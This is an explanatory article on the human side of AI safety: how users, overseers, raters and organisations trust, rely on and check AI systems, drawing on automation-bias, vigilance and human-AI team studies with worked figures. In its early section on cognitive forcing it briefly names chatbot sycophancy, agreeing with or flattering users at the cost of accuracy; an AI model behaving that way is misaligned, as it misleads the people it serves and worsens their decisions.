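# What social psychology and human-computer interaction contribute to AI safety

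## The people an AI safety measure depends on

AI safety is the research and practice of trying to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Much of the work consists of *technical measures*, which act on the AI system itself. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, test it for hazardous abilities and run automated monitors once it is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, and describes how organisations therefore use several layers, so that one may stop what another lets through.

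Some AI safety measures work only if people do their part. Chatbot makers tell users that the system can make mistakes and that they should check important information, but this notice protects people only if users do check. An automated monitor that flags a suspicious action often needs a person to read the flag and decide what to do. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser, also depend on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

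Three disciplines older than AI safety study the people a safety measure depends on. *Human-computer interaction* (HCI) studies how people use computer systems and how to design such systems for people. *Automation*, a chapter of an HCI textbook, says that users of an autonomous system have to know how to delegate a task, supervise it and step in if necessary. *Human factors* is the engineering discipline that studies human performance in technical systems such as cockpits and control rooms. Its professional body, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), says it aims to reduce human error, increase productivity, and improve safety and comfort.

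Social psychology studies how people affect one another's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. It is relevant to computers because people treat them in some respects as they treat other people. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See report that users with dominant personalities tended to like software that told them what they should "definitely" do, while submissive users preferred software that only suggested it.

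### Users, overseers, raters and organisations

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reads that output and decides on treatment is the tool's *user*.

Lee and See define *trust* as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whether or not the person trusts it. A doctor who distrusts a tool that flags bleeds may still follow it at four in the morning. A doctor who accepts the tool's output when it has missed a bleed shows *overreliance*, and one who overrules a correct flag shows *underreliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the right outputs and rejecting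 the wrong ones. It is easier with good *trust calibration*, the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it is.

A system's design can push users either way. An interface may include *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes people think before they see or accept an AI answer. The hospital's software, for example, could ask for the doctor's own reading before it shows the probability. Chatbots often push users the other way through *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse.

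An *overseer* is a person assigned to watch an AI system and correct or stop it, a task called *human oversight*. In the hospital, the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual change in a tool's accuracy. Gaube and colleagues stress that someone must assign overseers the job, train them, and leave them able to recognise trouble and act on it. They also distinguish three standards for oversight. The least demanding is that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. A more demanding standard is that the person detects individual errors, and the most demanding is that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

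Overseers and users are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves, and to *complacency*, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Psychologists have studied the causes of both for decades.

*Raters* judge a model's answers before it reaches users, either to train the model or to test it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people score or compare a model's answers, and the developer uses their judgments as a reward signal to adjust the model. A rater's mistakes therefore affect many more people than a user's. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will favour confident wrong answers for everybody. The problem is harder when raters cannot tell which answer is right. *Scalable oversight* refers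 to methods that help people judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than they do. The need for such methods led Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, to argue in 2019 that AI safety needs social scientists.

All of these people work within an *organisation*, which decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, whether the senior colleague gets time for audits, and who takes the blame when a doctor overrules a tool that turns out to have been right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army's training, doctrine and procedures created a bias towards trusting the system, while the Navy's created a bias towards trusting the human. Both approaches led to accidents, though of different kinds, so neither is simply the safe choice.

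The same authors describe how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting software, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Despite plenty of evidence against the software, those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves. A warning on a screen would not have changed their minds.

One person may hold several of these roles at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone who uses an agent wants a task done, has to approve the agent's actions, and may in doing so produce feedback for further training. A careless approval can then do damage when the action goes ahead, and again if training treats the approval as a sign that the action was good.

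Whether overreliance counts as a safety problem depends partly on how one defines "safety". Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that it does and object to classifying it as a user experience issue. They treat safety as a property of the whole deployment, including the people and institutions around the model, and argue that an organisation can formally keep human oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinise anything. They offer a framework but no new measurements, so the claim needs support from experiments. It is at least consistent with the hospital example, where a good scanner model and an exhausted radiologist can together produce a dangerous service.

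### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation does to such jobs. It discusses industrial process plants and flight decks, where designers might see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever they could. The operator was left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody had worked out how to automate. Mostly this meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it went wrong.

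Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, but after a long period of only monitoring, the same person may overshoot and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people best recall what they use often, and because they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who takes over suddenly also doesn't know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency doesn't allow that time. Lack of practice also matters more in an emergency, because something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

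Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". Alarms can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Compulsory logbooks do not solve the problem, since an operator can copy down figures without taking them in.

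A deeper problem, which applies directly to AI, is that a firm installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge reasoned that where people must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

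The paper proposes a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously instead of gradually, all of which add expense or inconvenience. It rejects making the computer fail more often, which would keep operators alert but make them stop trusting it. So the best automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training the operators who stand by.

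Some parts of Bainbridge's argument carry over to AI better than others. She drew on scattered studies and her knowledge of control rooms, and put few numbers on the ironies. Unlike a control-room operator, a chatbot user has no fine motor skill to lose and usually has time to think. But users may still lose skills they stop practising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians had become worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after AI support arrived, though this is weak evidence for a general law. The difficulty of checking a system that makes better decisions than its user applies to AI without special evidence, and it grows as models improve.

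In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms to describe how people and automation fit together badly. *Use* means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off, *misuse* that they rely on it too much, and *disuse* that they neglect it, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate functions without properly considering human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

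### Errors that pass a reviewer

The human part of a safety measure can undo progress on the technical part, as a calculation with illustrative figures shows. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases and a person reviews every one. The number of errors that get through is the number of cases times the system's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses. If the error rate is 2% and the reviewer misses 40% of the errors, then 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 80 errors get through.

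Now the developer halves the error rate to 1%. If the reviewer checked as carefully as before, 40 errors would get through. But the reviewer now seldom finds an error, so he or she checks less carefully and misses 70% of the errors.

| Situation | Errors made | Share missed | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 | 40% | 120 | 80 |
| Better model, equally careful reviewer | 100 | 40% | 60 | 40 |
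| Better model, less careful reviewer | 100 | 70% | 30 | 70 |

Halving the model's error rate has reduced the number of errors that get through only from 80 to 70, a quarter of the expected reduction. If the reviewer's miss rate had doubled to 80%, there would have been no reduction, and above 80% the better model would have let more errors through than the original. Such a decline in the reviewer's performance is plausible because catches become rarer, falling from about one in every 83 cases with the original model to one in every 333 with the better model and the tired reviewer. A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would raise the miss rate even if the reviewer's effort stayed the same.

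This calculation leaves out the correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The original model got 9,800 of its 10,000 answers right, so a reviewer who overrules 1% of those adds 98 errors, more than the 80 that went uncaught. A measure that makes people more suspicious can therefore reduce overreliance and still make the service worse. An experiment that counts only the errors people catch would not detect this.

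Testing the model alone reveals none of this, nor does it show how much human work a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The miss rate and the rate of wrongful overruling depend on the particular people, their workload and their screen, and can change when the model changes. Which of these quantities can researchers measure, which can they predict before a system goes into use, and which can anyone improve?

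## How trust becomes reliance, and how both are measured

Nobody who works with an AI system all day can check everything it produces, so people need some way to decide which outputs to accept without checking. Lee and See argue that when close supervision is impractical, people decide largely by trust, an attitude towards the system formed from what they know of it. Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, but studies of AI advice still use their definition of trust.

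### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See took a four-step sequence from social psychology. People form beliefs about a system, those beliefs produce trust (an attitude), trust produces an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

The beliefs concern the system's performance, process and purpose. *Performance* is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A doctor might know that the hospital's scan-reading tool found nearly every bleed last month, that it works poorly on images blurred by a moving patient, and that its maker designed it to move urgent scans up the queue, not to rule out bleeding. Each fact should affect how much the doctor relies on the tool, and in which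 cases.

People rarely have all this information, so they infer some of it. Operators who had read a description of a system's purpose trusted it on that basis before they had seen much of how it performed. Hearsay also affects trust. People respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but in one experiment, hearing gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this delay. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile.

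Well-placed trust requires more than good overall calibration. Lee and See add *resolution*, how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and *specificity*, whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of a user's questions correctly and the user estimates its accuracy at 90%. If most of the errors are in legal citations but the user trusts every answer equally, the correct estimate doesn't help the user find the errors.

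Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they see little that could change their minds. People who trust a system check it less and may not notice its occasional faults. When a system starts badly and then improves, people still trust and use it less than its later record would justify. A small unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large constant one, since operators can learn to work around a constant error.

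### Why trust scores do not show reliance

Whether people rely on a system depends on more than how much they trust it. Lee and See list workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation, lack of time and, above all, self-confidence. People who trust a system may still prefer their own judgment if they trust themselves more. In one experiment, people were more confident in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

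How much people say they trust a system therefore only partly predicts what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' answers to a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Trust can predict more when researchers track it closely over time. Lee and See cite work on a simulated plant in which an equation for the rise and fall of trust accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. A company that surveys its users only once gets weaker evidence, and two of the standard questionnaires on trust in automation are only weakly related to each other.

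A trust score is a single number for the whole system, so it cannot show whether a user was right to rely on it in each case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They conclude that feelings such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. For example, a user may give a system a high trust score simply because it tends to agree with them.

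### Counting switches and holds

Several behavioural measures are simple to collect. The *agreement fraction* is how often people's final answers match the AI's, and the *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, which gives a weight of 0.5. These measures show how much influence the AI has, but not whether that influence is good.

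Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do. The participant answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. The researchers set aside the cases where person and AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer there doesn't reveal whom the person relied on. Two shares describe the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
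- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person holds on to the right answer.

Take 100 invented cases in which the person alone would get 70 right and the AI alone 80.

| Who is right before the advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | Keeps the answer | 58 |
| Only the AI | 22 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
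| Only the person | 12 | Holds in 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 8 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 22, or 68%, and relative self-reliance is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. The person gained 15 right answers by switching and lost 7 by giving up correct ones, so the advice raised the score from 70 to 78. That is still below the AI's score of 80, and well below 92, the number of cases in which at least one of them had the right answer.

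The same figures can be used to compare the pair with the AI alone, which gets 80 answers right. Each correct hold adds one right answer to that total and each missed switch removes one, so the pair gets 80 + 5 − 7 = 78. Schemmer and colleagues state the general condition that the pair does better than the AI alone only if correct holds outnumber missed switches, provided that nothing changes in the cases where the person and the AI agreed.

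The person switched only somewhat more often when the AI was right (68% of disagreements) than when it was wrong (58%). Someone who switched equally often but at random would have scored about 76.5, so the person's ability to tell good advice from bad added only about 1.5 correct cases.

Results also depend heavily on the denominator. Older studies count how often people end up with the AI's answer when the AI is wrong. If the task has only two possible answers, the AI is wrong in 20 of the 100 cases, and the person ends up agreeing with it in 15 of those, overreliance is 75%. Schemmer's method leaves out the 8 cases in which the person would have been wrong anyway, so it gives 7 out of 12, or 58%. Underreliance is 7 out of 80 (about 9%) by the older count and 7 out of 22 (32%) by Schemmer's. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach and two using another, so percentages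 from different papers are often not comparable.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, participants switched to right advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because participants switched to wrong advice the other 28% of the time, about as often as they switched to right advice. They mostly kept their own answers, and since their unaided accuracy was only 55.5% on a task with two options, they had little basis for telling right advice from wrong.

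Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to correct advice and less likely to reject wrong advice. Both effects were weak, but they show why raising trust is a poor goal for a designer. It may reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. Design changes can have the same mixed effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice.

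Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures change the task by asking people for an answer before they see the advice. People may become attached to their first answer, or think harder than they otherwise would, and either would make them follow the AI less. Chatbot users usually see the answer before forming a view, so the experiment may understate how readily they would accept it.

### Do pairs beat the better partner?

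The invented pair's result, better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone, is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper uses Hedges' *g* to put different tasks on one scale, expressing the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

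Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The experiments varied greatly, so these averages combine successes and failures. The outcome depended mainly on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

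One research group ran two of the tasks in the analysis with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, and the results show the contrast. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They did not test this, and Schemmer's condition suggests an additional reason. The better the AI is relative to the person, the fewer chances the person has to correctly hold to their own answer, and the more chances they have to miss a switch to the AI's. If so, pairs will find it harder to beat the AI alone as models improve, unless people also get better at telling which answers are wrong.

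The effect also depended on the type of task. Human-AI pairs performed worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19) but, with only 34 comparisons, not clearly different from zero. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided a task in advance so that each side did the part it was better at.

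For AI safety, a person working with an AI should not always be compared with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation may be impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because the AI's behaviour does not match human values. In those cases, the relevant question is whether the AI helps the person. Average accuracy also counts every error equally. An overseer who lowers average accuracy by two cases in a hundred may still be worth having if one of the five AI errors they correctly stop would have killed somebody. Few of these experiments could detect that benefit, because most measured accuracy, error or quality across a whole set of cases.

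The experiments also predate most of the models people use today. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, still finds the same pattern: human-AI pairs do better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Some recent results look more favourable. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), pairs outperformed people alone by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, though this is an easier test than outperforming the better of the two. People gained even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave only one-way advice, pairs gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. Back-and-forth work may therefore bring out abilities that accepting or rejecting advice does not.

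Evidence from medicine suggests that combining human and AI judgment has unused potential. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that using a statistical rule to combine diagnoses from physicians and language models gave better results than either group achieved separately. Physicians who have to combine the diagnoses in their heads may not achieve the same gain. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI help did not differ significantly from the AI alone, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

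One reason for poor results may be that experiments seldom let people learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Participants never found out which answers had been right, so they had almost no information about what Lee and See call performance. Only ten papers included conditions that gave feedback. The estimate for those conditions was slightly above zero (*g* = 0.12) and for the rest slightly below (*g* = −0.17), with wide uncertainty around both. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so the difference may have other causes, but it is still a reason not to treat the average human–AI pair in these studies as the best that people can do.

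### Rejecting good advice

In the worked example, the person lost seven cases to overreliance, by giving up right answers, and seven to underreliance, by ignoring right advice. Discussions of AI safety usually concentrate on overreliance, but underreliance has a long history in automation. Lee and See describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of installing them. They also cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to neglect the automated aids. This may be because someone working with a machine feels solely responsible for the result, whereas two people can share responsibility.

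In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both findings can hold if people start with high expectations of machines and lose confidence in them after seeing errors. Lee and See had already reported that operators who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it when it proves imperfect. Whether either pattern does harm depends on how good the advice is.

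In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed reliance on AI in trivia tournaments, where the players were experienced and wanted to win. The 23 players, in nine teams, chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two agents and then settled on a final answer. Teams with AI did better than people or AI alone. They failed to take up a correct suggestion (underreliance) in 3.9% of opportunities and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other agent was right.

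The same teams could mute an agent to stop it from answering other questions for them. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, but 73% of the decisions to mute came too late. Players left unreliable agents running too long and also dismissed good suggestions, sometimes in the same game. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind today's, and with a more accurate model, more of the advice people reject will be right.

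In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and seven of the experiments only simulated the AI. Someone paid a few pence for each correct verdict on a hotel review has less reason to check the AI's answer than a radiologist does, and less knowledge to check it with. Such experiments are therefore better evidence of how reliance works than of how often a hospital should expect it to fail.

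### What counts as the right amount of reliance?

In the worked example, the pair fell 14 cases short of the possible 92, but it would be wrong to blame the person for all 14. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter standard from decision theory. They assume that the person can make their own prediction and sees the AI's recommendation before deciding. The benchmark is the best performance achievable by combining the information in the prediction and the recommendation, and the baseline is the performance of the person or the AI alone.

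This kind of reasoning changes the verdict on the 100 cases. Suppose the person knows only the two answers and each side's general record. When they disagree, the AI is right in 22 cases out of 34, so the best policy is always to follow it, which scores 80. Reaching 92 would take either luck or some further clue about who is right in each case, such as a blurred image or a sense of being unusually sure. The person scored 78. Compared with always following the AI, they lost about 3.5 cases by following it too seldom and regained about 1.5 by telling good advice from bad.

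If an AI is more accurate on average than its human overseer, and the overseer has no way to spot its errors, approving everything maximises accuracy. The overseer then adds nothing to accuracy, so the case for keeping one must rest on something else, such as some errors mattering more than others, or better tools that could supply clues to the AI's errors.

In 2025, Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline criticised the experiments more broadly, arguing that many never fully specify the decision problem. In Berger and colleagues' summary, some experiments give participants too little information for even an ideally rational person to identify the correct answer. On this view, researchers can use such studies to describe how people used AI advice, but have no standard for calling that use biased. A milder version of the criticism applies to the hotel review experiment, because participants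 did not know how accurate the AI was and got no feedback after two practice reviews.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object from the other direction, because they think the search for better-specified problems leaves out the decisions that matter most. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measures this is appropriate reliance, because the recommendation was correct. But the hiker had more to consider than the length of the path, and might have done better to wait, turn back or ask somebody with more experience.

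Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind trust calibration: somebody knows the correct answer, the standard for judging the system stays the same, and the goals and options are settled before the AI is consulted. The second assumption can fail because advice can change what a user wants. They accept that calibration is useful where all three assumptions hold, but object that researchers have extended it to medicine, law and personal advice without checking that they do. They reply to Guo and colleagues that the benchmark works only once the decision problem is settled, and to Hullman and colleagues that requiring fully specified problems excludes the settings of most interest.

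The objection limits what the measures cover more than it refutes them. Many oversight tasks have an answer that somebody can establish later, such as whether a patient was bleeding or whether an agent deleted the right file. For those tasks the shares of correct switches and holds are meaningful, and a hospital or software firm could collect them. The shares cannot be calculated when a patient is choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one, because nobody can sort such choices into right and wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same observation about personal and moral advice. Benk and Sokol suggest judging instead whether the person considered suitable goals and options, but they offer no way to measure this and admit that most people would hesitate to call the injured hiker's decision a success. Researchers can still study whether advice changes what people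 decide when there is no single right answer, as Anthropic has done in a trial.

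## Why people miss a machine's mistakes

People can miss a machine's mistake in two ways. In an *omission error*, the machine fails to flag a problem, so the person does nothing. In a *commission error*, the machine makes a wrong recommendation and the person follows it. For example, a doctor using a scan-reading tool commits an omission error by sending home a patient whose bleed the tool missed, and a commission error by treating a bleed the tool wrongly reported. Avoiding a commission error requires the doctor to question a finding already on the screen, while avoiding an omission error requires them to keep searching scans the tool hasn't flagged.

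### Students and pilots in flight simulators

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do the same simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and also watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For the half with the aid, an automated monitor announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the monitor was not perfectly reliable, but that the gauges and map always were.

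The eight flights included 100 events. The monitor gave no prompt for six events that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the monitor missed 41% of the unprompted events, while students without it missed only 3% of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students followed the wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

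Even so, the monitor raised the students' total scores. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the average number of correct responses used to calculate the table below.

| What the monitor did | Events | Correct with monitor | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Prompted wrongly | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
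| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 is the total for students without the monitor minus their other two scores. The monitor increased correct responses by about 11 where it was right and reduced them by about 6 where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, a monitor like this would raise the total as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one event in five. In a real cockpit, though, a missed engine fire would do far more harm than a late radio call.

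Professional pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Asking overseers afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked.

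### Attention, time and rarity

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both kinds of error to attention. People with several things to do give little attention to a machine that usually works. Each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping seems more reasonable, so they check even less. When the machine does make a mistake, they may not be looking, or they may look at a gauge with the correct reading without taking it in, and so follow the machine's wrong instruction.

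Experiments support much of this account. In 1993 Parasuraman and two colleagues had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system looked after the engines. People caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability. People whose only task was to monitor the engines detected failures very well in both conditions. In 2007 Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable.

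The student experiment fits this account less well. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved, but students with the monitor steered no better than the others and did not find the work easier. Skitka and her colleagues also suggested *social loafing*, people's tendency to put less effort into a task when they share it with others, as an explanation. People may treat a computer as one of the team. Students who felt that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). They reported this feeling after the flights, however, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

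Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring comes from experiments like those of the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the 1940s Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more of the double steps within the first half-hour, although they had no other task.

Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rarer.

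Some of those misses came from hasty key presses. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last response, and most of the effect disappeared. Hasty key presses are less likely to explain misses in a clinic. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added cancer cases to radiologists' ordinary breast-screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the cases in a set where half had cancer.

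Even a careful checker who aims to be right as often as possible should miss a larger share of errors as errors get rarer. Imagine a reviewer who scores each AI output by how suspicious it looks. Correct outputs score 0 on average and wrong ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the scores overlap. The reviewer rejects every output that scores above some threshold. Under signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgments, the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts is 1 + ½ ln(*c*/*w*), where *c* is the share of outputs that are correct and *w* the share that are wrong.

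| Outputs that are wrong | Best threshold | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones in every row. But rejecting an output takes more evidence when the system is more reliable, because a suspicious-looking output from a reliable system is usually correct. Wolfe's volunteers changed far less than this ideal reviewer would.

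An organisation can ask reviewers to be more vigilant, but it has to accept more false alarms. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the organisation wants a reviewer to miss only 16% of those errors, the threshold has to go back to 1. Among 10,000 outputs, the reviewer then catches 84 errors and wrongly rejects about 1,570 correct outputs. A reviewer will only work that way if the organisation treats a miss as about 99 times as bad as a needless rejection. Many employers treat needless rejections as worse than misses, because they notice every delay and only occasionally discover a miss.

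### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with predictions from a working AI model. The model identified cells accurately in about half of the images. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

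The AI improved the estimates on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI also led some experts to abandon correct judgments. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common form of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. In only 29, an expert who had been wrong alone ended up right after seeing a correct prediction. The AI therefore did more harm than good at the threshold that matters for treatment, even though it reduced the average error.

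The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. But the figure may also include changes the AI didn't cause, because no group judged the images twice without AI. An expert whose first estimate was 24% might have said 27% two weeks later anyway, and the study would count that as automation bias if the AI's estimate was also above the cutoff.

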